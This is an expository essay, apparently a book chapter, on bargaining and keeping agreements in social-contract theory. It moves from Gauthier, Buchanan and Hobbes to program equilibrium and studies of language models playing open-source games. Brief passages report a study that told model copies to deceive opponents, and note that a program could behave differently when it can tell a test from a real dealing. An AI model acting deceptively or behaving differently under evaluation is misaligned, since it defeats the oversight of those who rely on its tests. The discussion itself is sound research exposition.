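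In 1993 Gauthier abandoned this argument for the Nash solution, but by 2013 he had returned to something close to his original rule, under the name of maximin proportionate gain. A party's potential gain is the difference between what it would have with all the benefits of cooperation and what it would have with none of them. Its proportionate gain is its actual gain divided by its potential gain. The parties choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. In the valley, she gets 66.7 of a possible 100 and he gets 33.3 of a possible 50, so both get two-thirds. A proportionate gain of two-thirds is a relative concession of one-third, so the answer is the same as under the original rule.

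Gauthier's justification had changed, though. He no longer treated the parties as maximizers striking a bargain. He now thought that rational agents aim for a Pareto-optimal outcome and do not leave benefits of cooperation unused. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) has a social contract set the terms on which they coordinate when the market's invisible hand does not coordinate them. Moehler, in the abstract printed in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Rational Choice Theory*, agrees with him that orthodox rational choice theory cannot justify maximin proportionate gain. This is a large concession for a theory meant to persuade any rational agent, because there are many Pareto-optimal outcomes, and wanting to reach one does not determine which one to choose.

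### Counting gains from force

Whichever rule the parties use, they need a baseline from which to measure their gains. The most obvious one is what would actually happen without an agreement. James Buchanan developed this approach in *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter available on Econlib. He did not want to assume that people are equal, because a theory that relied on their equality would fail if they were not.

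Buchanan imagines two people on an island with no law. If they ignored each other, one would do six units of work to get ten bananas and the other five units to get twelve. This cannot last, because each could do better by stealing from an unguarded store. So each divides their effort among gathering, stealing, and hiding and guarding what they have. They adjust until they reach an equilibrium, which Buchanan calls the natural distribution, a term he takes from Winston Bush. It is wasteful but predictable, and the parties can bargain from it. They have reason to agree first on a disarmament contract, in which each steals and guards less in return for the other doing the same.

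Buchanan shows that the parties might not each keep what they produce once they disarm. A poor gatherer who steals well may be better off in the natural distribution than living on what he gathers, so he will refuse to disarm unless the other party first hands over some goods. The same can happen when one party has scruples about stealing and the other has none. If the difference in strength is great enough, the agreement may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong in exchange for a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan admits that this is a somewhat tortuous way to interpret slavery, but he includes it because he wants his theory to cover every case.

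In the valley, (40, 0) is the natural distribution once the walls are up. ("What changes when one party is stronger" models how strength produces such numbers.) Nash and, later, the economist John Harsanyi started instead from the threat point, where each party carries out its most effective threat. Suppose the lexicographer could flood the marsh if bargaining broke down, which would lower her payoff from 40 to 10 and his from 0 to −10. Under the Nash rule, they would then settle at (60, 40) instead of (70, 30). He gains 10 from the threat because carrying it out would hurt her more than him.

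Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice, remarking that "to each according to his threat advantage" is hardly a principle of fairness. In *Right Constraints*, Lehning argues that any unfairness in the initial position of Gauthier's theory is likely to carry through the bargaining into the result. A fair rule for dividing gains cannot correct this, because the gains are measured from the unfair starting point.

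### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier (1986) rejects both the natural distribution and the threat point, and replaces them with his own version of the Lockean proviso. John Locke held that someone who takes land or goods out of common ownership must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read this as a ban on making others worse off. Gauthier's version forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid a loss themselves. To apply it, one compares each party's situation with what that party could have expected if the other had been absent.

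The comparison with absence gives some surprising results, which Torek (1994) shows in *Liberties, Not Rights* using Gauthier's examples. Someone who dumps waste in a river harms the people downstream, but if she has no other dealings with them, she does not violate the proviso, because she would be just as well off if they weren't there. Someone who seizes a crop that another person has grown does violate it, since there would have been no crop without the grower. She may take the crop if she fully compensates him for his work and for the use he meant to make of it, even if he could have sold it for more.

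Raiding the lexicographer's stores is like seizing the crop. Suppose that each neighbour, left alone, could reach a utility of 20, and that the marsh-keeper raises his to 40 by raiding. The proviso cancels this gain, so the no-agreement point becomes (20, 20). The Nash and egalitarian rules now give (50, 50), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which for two parties is Gauthier's, still gives an unequal (60, 40). But under Gauthier's rule the lexicographer now gets 40 instead of about 27.3, and her walls no longer affect the terms.

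A party with walls will want to know why she should bargain as if she had none. Contractarians are supposed to derive moral rules from an agreement, but a ban on taking advantage looks like a moral rule that the parties must obey before they agree on anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Contractarianism* entry describes the dilemma. If a contractarian relies on prior moral norms, it isn't clear what the agreement adds, but without any constraint on the starting point, the result may reflect only who can threaten whom.

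### Masters and slaves

Gauthier answers that lasting cooperation requires the proviso, so any party that wants to cooperate has reason to accept it, whatever its goals. He illustrates this with a story about a society of masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work but have to pay to coerce them, and the slaves suffer both the coercion and the work. Someone proposes a bargain in which the masters give up coercion and the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off than under slavery. But once the masters have given up coercion, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving, because they agreed to serve only to escape it.

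Gauthier makes the same objection to Buchanan. If the lexicographer pays the marsh-keeper not to raid him, he rewards her for predation she has already given up and encourages others to start raiding so they can also be paid to stop. Gauthier also argues that her threat to go back to war is unreal, because a return to the natural distribution would benefit nobody.

The numbers support part of this argument. Suppose the neighbours have agreed on (70, 30) and she has stopped raiding. He now announces that he will cooperate only on terms of (50, 50). She would get 40 if she went back to raiding and 50 if she accepted, so she does better to accept. Her threat to raid therefore cannot hold him to the original bargain. The threat could stop him from offering her less than 40, but Gauthier's terms of (60, 40) already give her 60.

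The argument weakens if raiding brings her more or if she never stops. If her walls brought her 65 without an agreement, she would refuse Gauthier's 60, and her threat to raid would be real. If she can go on raiding while they negotiate, each day of delay leaves her with something and him with nothing, so she can hold out for more than 50. Buchanan also replies that, when there are only two people, each keeps to the agreement because they expect the other to retaliate against a defection, and the other would indeed do better by fighting than by putting up with it. He adds that this restraint fades as the group grows, since one person's behaviour then has little effect on anyone else's.

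Gauthier holds that coerced terms tend to be unstable, and that where they last they depend on ideologies, entrenched history or unequal technology. Slavery lasted for centuries in many places. The masters in his example made the mistake of giving up their weapons before they had secured the service, and masters who kept their weapons would not have faced the same refusal. So the instability gives a party reason to accept the proviso when it needs willing partners and cannot easily coerce them, but it doesn't show that the proviso binds every rational agent.

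Contractarians rule out agreements made under threat of violence because such agreements leave the threatened party no more secure than the state of nature did. But the encyclopedia's *Contractarianism* entry also points out that giving way to violence is hard to distinguish from accepting bad terms to escape poverty. The proviso distinguishes the two by what the other party caused. If the lexicographer would starve without the other party, that party may drive a very hard bargain over food without violating the proviso.

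Torek thinks the proviso does not even establish the property rights Gauthier wanted from it. He discusses Gauthier's example, borrowed from Buchanan, of a simple world where a useful good falls from the sky onto each person. Gauthier concludes that each should keep what lands on him. But if the lexicographer had not been there, his portion would have landed on the ground and the marsh-keeper would have found it. Taking it gives her nothing she would not have had in his absence, so the proviso allows it.

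The same reasoning applies to land. Suppose a farmer grows corn on the best soil, which a neighbour would otherwise have used. The neighbour may take enough of his corn to make up for the poorer soil she was left with, and owes him nothing for it. In one of Torek's cases, she is allergic to corn and burns it to enrich her own field. He concludes that the proviso leaves people largely free to use things but gives them few rights to exclude others. So even parties who agree to disregard gains from force could disagree about who brought what to the bargain.

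### Disagreement among rational parties

Suppose the neighbours now accept (0, 0) as the no-agreement point. She follows Gauthier's rule and demands 66.7, while he follows Nash's and demands 50. No agreement gives them both what they ask. If each refuses to accept less, they go to war and get nothing, even though each followed a rule that a respected theorist has defended as rational.

They can fail in the same way if they accept the same rule but disagree about the facts. Buchanan writes in Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* that the terms depend on real or perceived differences between people. If the marsh-keeper believes that her walls would bring her 40 in a war and the lexicographer believes they would soon fall, then under the Nash rule she should ask for 70 and he should ask for 50.

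Larger groups have a further problem, because some members may do better by leaving together. Suppose three neighbours can produce 120 cartloads of timber together, any two can produce 100 without the third, and nobody can produce anything alone. An equal division gives each of them 40, but two of them could leave and take 50 each. No division of the 120 prevents this, because every pair would need at least 100 to stay, which would take 150 cartloads in all. A social contract has many parties, so a solution that compares only individual gains leaves out what some of them could gain by acting together.

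A more careful account of rationality may not settle which solution is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Nash's is the most favoured today, but that critics have contested every axiom to some degree. John Thrasher argues that even symmetry is a substantive constraint which contractarians are not entitled to assume. The axioms of expected utility do not require an agent to expect an equal share in an even contest. In a simple demand game, two people each write down how much of a pot of money they want, and each gets that amount only if the two demands add up to no more than the pot. If both expect a split of 60 to 40, neither can do better by changing their own demand, and the same is true of 50 to 50 and of 90 to 10.

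In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining itself, with parties who take turns making offers and lose from delay. In certain cases the result matches Nash's solution, although Rubinstein did not assume Nash's axioms. This supports the Nash solution for parties who bargain this way. But if one party can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that party can keep nearly the whole gain, so the parties would have to agree on the procedure before they could rely on it.

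### Settling by convention

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, treats the definition of fairness as a coordination problem. Agents willing to keep any fair bargain still need to share an idea of what is fair, much as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. On this view, it matters more that the parties adopt the same solution than which one they adopt.

The economist Robert Sugden argues that bargaining problems have no unique solution unless theorists add unrealistic or controversial assumptions. In his account, people settle on terms by convention. They repeatedly meet the same kind of conflict, notice some feature that distinguishes one party's position from the other's, and come to expect everyone to act on it. One of his examples is a Yorkshire fishing village where people gathered driftwood after storms. Whoever reached a stretch of shore first could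 pile up the wood and put two stones on top, and the others left it alone. Nobody had to calculate utilities, and no villager could gain by ignoring the rule if the others would defend their own piles and leave his alone.

In the Econlib chapter on constitutional contract, Buchanan says that parties who cannot negotiate detailed terms may settle on a simple arrangement that everyone knows, such as an end to all stealing, even if a more elaborate agreement would be better for both. Thomas Schelling had already shown how such obvious answers help people coordinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bargaining experiments have also found that norms and conventions are important in determining what people agree to.

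The game theorist Ken Binmore traces convention back to biological and social evolution. He distinguishes the "game of life", the real opportunities and dangers that people face, from the "game of morals", which they use to choose among the many stable ways of living together that the game of life allows. Evolution shapes both. Binmore claims that people who bargain under these conditions will reach something very much like Rawls's theory of justice, without starting from moral premises. Evolution can also supply the comparisons of utility that the egalitarian solution needs, because people who have long lived together come to share standards of who needs what. But Binmore thinks these standards shift over time to reflect bargaining power, so what a society regards as fair moves towards the Nash solution. If he is right, a convention will not protect a weaker party indefinitely.

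Convention explains how neighbours with a common past can agree when reason alone does not settle the terms. It helps the marsh-keeper and the lexicographer less if they have only just met. They could draw lots, a device Hobbes proposed, with an even chance of her terms, (66.7, 33.3), or his, (50, 50). This would be worth about 58.3 to her and 41.7 to him, and it wastes nothing, because the average of the two agreements is also on the frontier. But if she insists on a three-in-four chance of her own terms, they are bargaining again, and the outcome once more depends on what each expects the other to accept.

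## Keeping the agreement without an enforcer

Suppose the neighbours have drawn lots, settled on terms and stopped raiding. One week the lexicographer goes away and leaves his stores full, and nobody would stop the marsh-keeper from emptying them. She agreed to leave them alone, but he has already kept his side of the agreement, and it is hard to see what she would gain by keeping hers.

### Hobbes and the Foole

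In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives this doubt to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole admits that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, since everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment. He mainly means breaches that gain a man so much that he need no longer fear the power of others, as when an heir kills his father to get the crown.

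Hobbes's argument covers cases where some power can compel performance, or where the other party has already performed, as the lexicographer has. He does not count promises where neither side has any security as covenants. He argues that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a lucky escape does not make a ruinous gamble reasonable. He also argues that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive his helpers can join or stay in a society only if the others misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes thinks that seizing a crown is unreasonable too, because the attempt will probably fail and a success would teach others to try the same.

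This is a good answer to a Foole who announces his views, but Hobbes says that the Foole speaks in his heart and only "sometimes also with his tongue". A quiet Foole can hide his views and keep his word except when he is nearly certain to get away with breaking it. Hobbes can reply that nobody is ever quite certain, but then his answer depends on the odds of discovery. If the marsh-keeper would gain 2 from a breach that stays secret and lose 20 from one that is discovered, she gains on average by breaching whenever the chance of discovery is below one in eleven. So Hobbes shows that breaking covenants is usually imprudent, at least for someone who needs allies, but the Foole asked whether it is always imprudent.

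### Repetition

Game theorists have made Hobbes's point about allies more precise by studying parties who meet repeatedly. Suppose the neighbours face the same choice every season, with no known last season. The payoffs are as before, with *T* = 5 for raiding a peaceful neighbour, *R* = 3 for mutual peace and *P* = 1 for mutual raiding. Each neighbour leaves the other alone until one of them raids, after which both raid every season.

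Whether this threat is enough depends on how much each cares about later seasons. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that an agent gives to a payoff next season compared with the same payoff now. It is low if the agent is impatient, and also if the dealings may soon end. Keeping the peace for ever is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Raiding now brings *T* once and *P* in every later season, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Peace is at least as good when

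δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the neighbours this threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, at which peace and raiding are both worth 6. If δ is 0.8, peace is worth 15 and raiding 9. If δ is 0.3, peace is worth about 4.3 and raiding about 5.4. A lexicographer who has reached the letter Z, and will care about nothing after finishing the dictionary, may have a discount factor well below the threshold.

This works even if neither neighbour is honest or cares that they made an agreement. Repetition gives agents with almost any long-term goal a reason to keep the peace, which makes it very attractive to a contractarian. But it doesn't settle the terms. Permanent raiding is also an equilibrium, and so are many unequal versions of peace if the neighbours are patient enough, which means they still have to solve the bargaining problem.

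Repetition also fails to keep the peace if both know which season will be the last. Nothing they do in that season can affect a later one, so both raid. Since they will raid in the last season whatever happens, they gain nothing by holding back in the season before, so they raid then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, back to the first.

The threat also works only if each can tell who broke the peace. Suppose the lexicographer can trace a raid to the marsh-keeper with probability *d*, and doesn't retaliate when he can't. With these payoffs the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *d*), which is about 0.67 if he traces half of her raids and 0.8 if he traces a quarter. If he can trace none, the threshold is 1, which nobody who discounts the future can meet. Gyges with his ring is in that position, so repetition gives him no reason to stop.

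### Constrained maximization

Gauthier wanted a reason to keep agreements even in one-off dealings, where nobody can retaliate later. In *Morals by Agreement*, he compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer breaks an agreement whenever breaking it pays. A constrained maximizer keeps fair agreements with people she expects to do the same, even when she could do better by breaking them. She treats people she expects to cheat just as a straightforward maximizer would.

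McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that constrained and straightforward maximizers can both be expected to play tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copying the other party's last move. They differ in the last round of a finite series, where only the constrained maximizer cooperates, and only if she expects the other party to be one too.

Gauthier asks which disposition an agent would choose if she cared only about her own goals. Suppose first that everyone's disposition is visible. Two constrained maximizers who meet will cooperate, but nobody will trust a straightforward maximizer, so he never gets the chance to gain by betraying a partner. In McClennen's reading, the constrained maximizer does better because of the opportunities she gets, not because of how she chooses once she has them.

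Real dispositions are only partly visible, and Gauthier calls people translucent. He sets the value of exploiting someone at 1 and the value of being the victim at 0, with cooperation worth *u*″ and no cooperation worth *u*′ in between. The result then depends on three more quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
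- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward one for her own kind while he sees what she is, so that he exploits her.

In all other meetings both parties get *u*′. A constrained maximizer can therefore expect *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′, where the middle part is what she gains from partners and the last part is what she loses to cheats. A straightforward maximizer can expect *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′). Constrained maximization pays when the first is larger, which comes to

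*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)].

The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting cheats, so it shrinks as constrained maximizers become more common.

If *u*″ is 2/3, *u*′ is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximizers, the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and fall victim to a cheat 20 per cent of the time, the ratio of *p* to *q* is 4, and their expected payoff is about 0.43, against 0.40 for straightforward maximizers. If the figures are 60 and 30 per cent, the ratio is only 2, and the expected payoffs are about 0.38 and 0.43. The table also gives the ratio for the neighbours' payoffs, rescaled so that 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

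| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio needed if *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3 | Ratio needed for the neighbours' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 11 | 6.5 |
| 50 per cent | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90 per cent | 2.11 | 2.06 |

So the argument works best where most people are already trustworthy. The required ratio grows without limit as their share falls towards zero, so a few constrained maximizers among many cheats will do badly unless they are very good judges of character or can deal mostly with one another. The ratio also grows when the gain from cooperation is smaller. If cooperation were worth 0.4 instead of 2/3, with everything else as in Gauthier's example, the ratio for an evenly mixed population would rise from 3 to 15.

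The argument also assumes that an agent can take the other parties' dispositions as fixed when she chooses her own. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, considers what happens if they aren't fixed, and also shows that visible cheats can survive in a larger group. In his example, two constrained maximizers, Row and Column, share a three-person prisoner's dilemma with Level, who will defect whatever they do. Row and Column get 3 each if they cooperate anyway and 2 each if all three defect, so they cooperate, and Level benefits even though they know he will defect. Row cannot gain by copying him, because if Row defected too, cooperation would bring Column only 1, so Column would also defect and Row would get 2. Constraint benefits Row and Column but not Level because Level's defection leaves enough cooperation for the other two to want to continue, while a second defection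 would not, and not because of any difference in their characters.

### Whether the act is rational too

Suppose the inequality holds and the marsh-keeper has become a constrained maximizer. The lexicographer saw this, trusted her, kept his side of the agreement and left on his journey. She can now get 5 by raiding or 3 by holding back, and her disposition can do her no more good in this dealing. Gauthier thinks that if it is rational for her to have the disposition, it is also rational for her to act on it. Many of his critics agree that it is rational to have the disposition but deny that it is rational to act on it.

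An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A robber threatens a man's children to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was rational, but what he does under its influence isn't. In a milder case from Sobel, a person is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever gain it. Losing the desire would be useful to this person, but that doesn't make the desire irrational, since wealth may be well worth wanting. Sobel concludes that whether a preference is rational is a separate question from whether it is worth cultivating.

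McClennen replies that the marsh-keeper need not be like the drugged man. In what he calls resolute choice, a person settles on the best plan open to her and then carries it out, and her earlier choice of the plan affects which act she prefers when the time comes. If she considers the outcomes on their own, she would still rather have 5 than 3. But she prefers to leave the stores alone, because doing so is her part of a plan that brought her 3 when she would otherwise have had 1. On this account she does nothing against her preferences at the moment of choice, which is why McClennen finds it a little misleading to call her a constrained maximizer.

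McClennen argues that the plan she would have liked best, winning the lexicographer's trust and then raiding him, was never available because he would have seen it coming. Keeping the agreement was her best available plan, and she is the one who loses if she can't stick to it. McClennen stresses that this is a standard of individual rationality, so she has reason to cooperate for her own sake, even if she owes the lexicographer nothing.

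This agent is coherent, and enviable because she gets the benefits of trust without paying anyone to hold her to her word. But a critic will ask why the plan should still count once the other party has left. McClennen says that preferences that vary with context can be useful and hence rational, though he admits that most theorists have been inclined to disagree. Sobel denies that being useful makes such preferences rational. I don't see how either side can settle this from premises the other accepts, because they disagree about whether rationality applies first to plans or to acts.

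For contractarians the practical upshot is mixed. An agent that can still shape its own character, and that expects others to see the result, has a good reason to become resolute before it deals with anyone. An agent that is a straightforward maximizer already, and happens to have a partner who trusted it by mistake, gets no reason from this argument to hold back. (Gauthier also wants agents to keep terms that they never actually agreed to, which raises further objections that a later section takes up.)

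### Faking the disposition

In the argument so far, the marsh-keeper benefits from seeming trustworthy. If she can fool the others, she gets 5, while an honest agent gets 3. McClennen grants that she would like this outcome best, and rules it out only by assuming that agents' dispositions are transparent to one another.

Gauthier's inequality shows how much damage convincing cheats would do. Suppose cheats fool constrained maximizers exactly as often as constrained maximizers recognise each other, so that *p* equals *q* and the ratio is 1. The first term on the right is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone is worth more than cooperating with them. So constrained maximization can't be the better strategy, however many others practise it. Gauthier sensibly thought that constrained maximizers had to get better at telling the two types apart, but cheats have just as much reason to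 get better at disguising themselves.

The hardest fake to spot is someone who keeps her word in almost every situation and would break it only for a huge prize she could take in secret. Her record is spotless, and even she may not know what she would do. To tell her from a constrained maximizer, the lexicographer would have to know how she would act in a situation that has never come up.

Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objects that Gauthier never explains how agents come to internalise the disposition. He proposes that repeated dealings produce social conventions, which support cooperative behaviour and spread information about who can be relied on. This is a more believable account of how real people come to trust each other, but it again depends on the conditions needed for repeated dealings. It therefore offers less in a one-off dealing between strangers who share no conventions.

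### Programs that read each other

Faking would be much harder for an agent whose workings were open to view. Computer programs can come close to this, because a program's source code determines what it does with a given input. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee separately described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads its opponent's source code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

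In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz treated the choice of program as a game. Each player submits a program, the programs read each other, and their moves determine the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can do better by replacing only its own. If the neighbours both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If the marsh-keeper submits anything else, the lexicographer's CliqueBot defects and the marsh-keeper gets at most 1. Peace is therefore an equilibrium of this game, though the neighbours play only once and peace is not an equilibrium of the original table.

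CliqueBot needs each program to see the other's exact text, and it cooperates only if that text is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that it defects even against a copy of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. Agents with diverse goals and separate histories are unlikely to have written identical programs, so this form of cooperation would mostly be useful to copies.

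### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a cooperative partner however its author had written it. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This result is less obvious, because each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates, and one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Let *A* be the statement that the marsh-keeper's FairBot cooperates, and *B* the statement that the lexicographer's does.

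1. If there is a proof of *A*, his program finds it and cooperates, so *B* is true. In the same way, a proof of *B* makes *A* true.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, it is true.
3. The proof system can establish step 2 for itself, since it follows from the two programs' code.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement.
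5. So there is a proof of "*A* and *B*". Both programs find what they were looking for, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides this claim into two parts, that the pair cooperates and that neither player gains by switching. The second part holds because a replacement that defects against FairBot will be met with defection and get 1 instead of 3.

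FairBot still needs the opponent's full source code, but the two programs no longer have to be alike. They can use different programming languages and even somewhat different systems of logic, and neither needs information about the other's goal. This is a real advance on CliqueBot for a theory about agents with nothing in common.

Barasz and colleagues object that FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have defected and got 5. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and it exploits unconditional cooperators. They defend this exploitation with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate and make the patient much sicker. The virus "cooperates" by not doing so, but nobody thinks the patient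 should repay it by infecting friends. A contractarian also has to take less comfortable cases seriously, because any agent that will cooperate whatever happens gives a PrudentBot no reason to cooperate in return.

No program does best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. When a game has several cooperative outcomes, using programs like these turns it into a bargaining problem but doesn't solve it. Barasz and colleagues note that the method needs a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations. They don't think it applies directly to human beings, or straightforwardly to governments and companies.

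The exchange of code hides a further assumption, which is that the program each player shows is the one that will run. McClennen discusses a similar arrangement, in which players announce their moves, revise them after seeing the other's announcement, and leave a referee to carry them out once both stand pat. Even a straightforward maximizer would cooperate under those rules, he says, because they make it impossible to defect alone. The same is true of a player who submits a FairBot. Once the program is in, she has no later moment at which to reconsider, so the objection about rational dispositions and irrational acts doesn't arise. Program equilibrium avoids that objection without answering it. ("Enforced contracts and how artificial agents use them" looks at arrangements that openly rely on something outside the parties.)

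### How much each side has to see

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study partial transparency. In their model, each program receives a possibly vague belief about which program it faces. They prove a result that makes the objection from faking precise. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it might submit, it could play any move it liked by substituting a program that its opponent can't tell from the first. If both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria in pure strategies are the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Cooperation therefore depends on whether a player can see the features that determine the other's behaviour, and no amount of other information helps.

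Testing a partner has the same weakness. If the lexicographer learns about the marsh-keeper's program only by trying it on sample cases, she can make it behave differently in all other cases. His tests will deter her from doing this only if her program can't distinguish a test from a real interaction.

The same researchers also ran simulations with eight programs, including one that cooperates only if it finds a proof of cooperation within a fixed length. With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but when they let successful programs spread, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In most cases the proof-seeking program survived alongside simpler ones that it cooperates with. When Duclaux and colleagues reduced what the programs could see, cooperation generally fell, except in some narrow ranges where transparency was already low. The exact figures depend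 on which programs they included, but several other selections gave broadly similar results.

### Language models as readers

Proving what an arbitrary program will do is rarely practical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 whose entrants could read each other's source code. The top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models offer a rougher method, since they can judge what a program or written policy will probably do without proving it.

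Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. That is impressive, but a model that misjudges roughly one program in eight could still be fooled by some programs that only appear cooperative.

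They then had a model, Kimi K2, write programs that could read their opponents' code, and let it rewrite them over ten rounds of play. They told some copies to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of which types would spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player, the plain payoff-maximizers displaced both.

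These results are only limited evidence about the effects of transparency. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they drifted towards simple strategies like tit-for-tat. Each match lasted ten moves, so repetition could explain much of the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also note that strategies of this kind may have been in the model's training data.

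Glass has each player submit a short document in ordinary language instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes it all, and a language model decides which by applying the dictator's document to the recipient's. Every player takes both roles against every other. Of nine strategies, one that shares only with those who would share with it scored highest, at 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models judged the same pairs and agreed with the first on more than 95 per cent of decisions.

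Receiving a share in this game was worth about five times what a player lost by giving one, which favored cooperation. The judge, a language model, also favored it. When two players would each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking are consistent outcomes, and the documents don't determine which one occurs. FairBot reaches cooperation in such a case because of Löb's theorem. In this game, the players cooperated because the judge chose the friendlier reading, which Glass treats as a feature of the arena and not of the strategies.

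Players who could read each other perfectly well still disagreed about how to treat those who shared with everyone. One strategy took from these unconditional sharers because they also fed cheats, and another punished anyone who took from them. Glass simulated 2,000 starting populations under strong selection for high scores. About 80 per cent ended with the first norm in force and the unconditional sharers gone. In the rest, the second norm protected the sharers and they survived. Which norm won depended mostly on how common each had been at the start.

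## Enforced contracts and how artificial agents use them

Hobbes's second answer to the Foole is that the parties should hand over their combined strength to a sovereign, who can then punish anyone who breaks the peace. He argues in *Leviathan* that this is necessary because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words." This answer doesn't depend on anyone being trustworthy or easy to read.

The sovereign changes the parties' payoffs without changing their goals. In the neighbours' table, a penalty of 3 on every raid made peace the only equilibrium, although the marsh-keeper still cared only about her herons. Enforcement requires only that she care about avoiding the penalty, whereas repetition could restrain her only if she was patient, and constrained maximization could benefit her only if others could judge her character.

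Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, built this answer into a game for learning agents, programs that adjust their behaviour by trial and error to maximise their reward. Such programs often fail to cooperate when defecting brings rewards sooner. Long's agents took account of how the others were learning, and could vote by majority to set up a sovereign that adjusted everyone's rewards. He reports that they came to cooperate.

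### A fine that both parties sign

A majority can bind a minority in Long's game, but contractarians would prefer terms that every party has its own reason to accept. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study contracts that any agent can veto. Their simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets -2 if both defect and -1 if both cooperate. The contract makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

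| What the agents do | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One defects | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

With the contract in force, an agent whose partner cooperates loses 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1.5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases, and any fine above 1 would have the same effect. Before they play, each agent can see that it will lose 2 if either refuses the contract and 1 if both accept, so both sign.

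The agents give up much less than Hobbes asked people to. They can still defect, and have only agreed to a penalty when they do. Christoffersen and his co-authors contrast this with contracts that commit an agent to a particular action. In one of their games, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, and cleaning the river earns no reward. No agent would bind itself to clean for nothing, but it may well agree to clean in exchange for a share of the apples. A voluntary gift afterwards would not be enough, because the other agent has no reason to give it once the river is clean.

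They study games in which everyone can observe the state of play and one agent proposes a contract from a wide enough range. They prove that in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats, the agents earn the highest total reward the game allows. The other agents will accept any contract at least as good for them as refusing, and the proposer can keep the rest. A self-interested proposer therefore chooses a contract that makes the total as large as possible.

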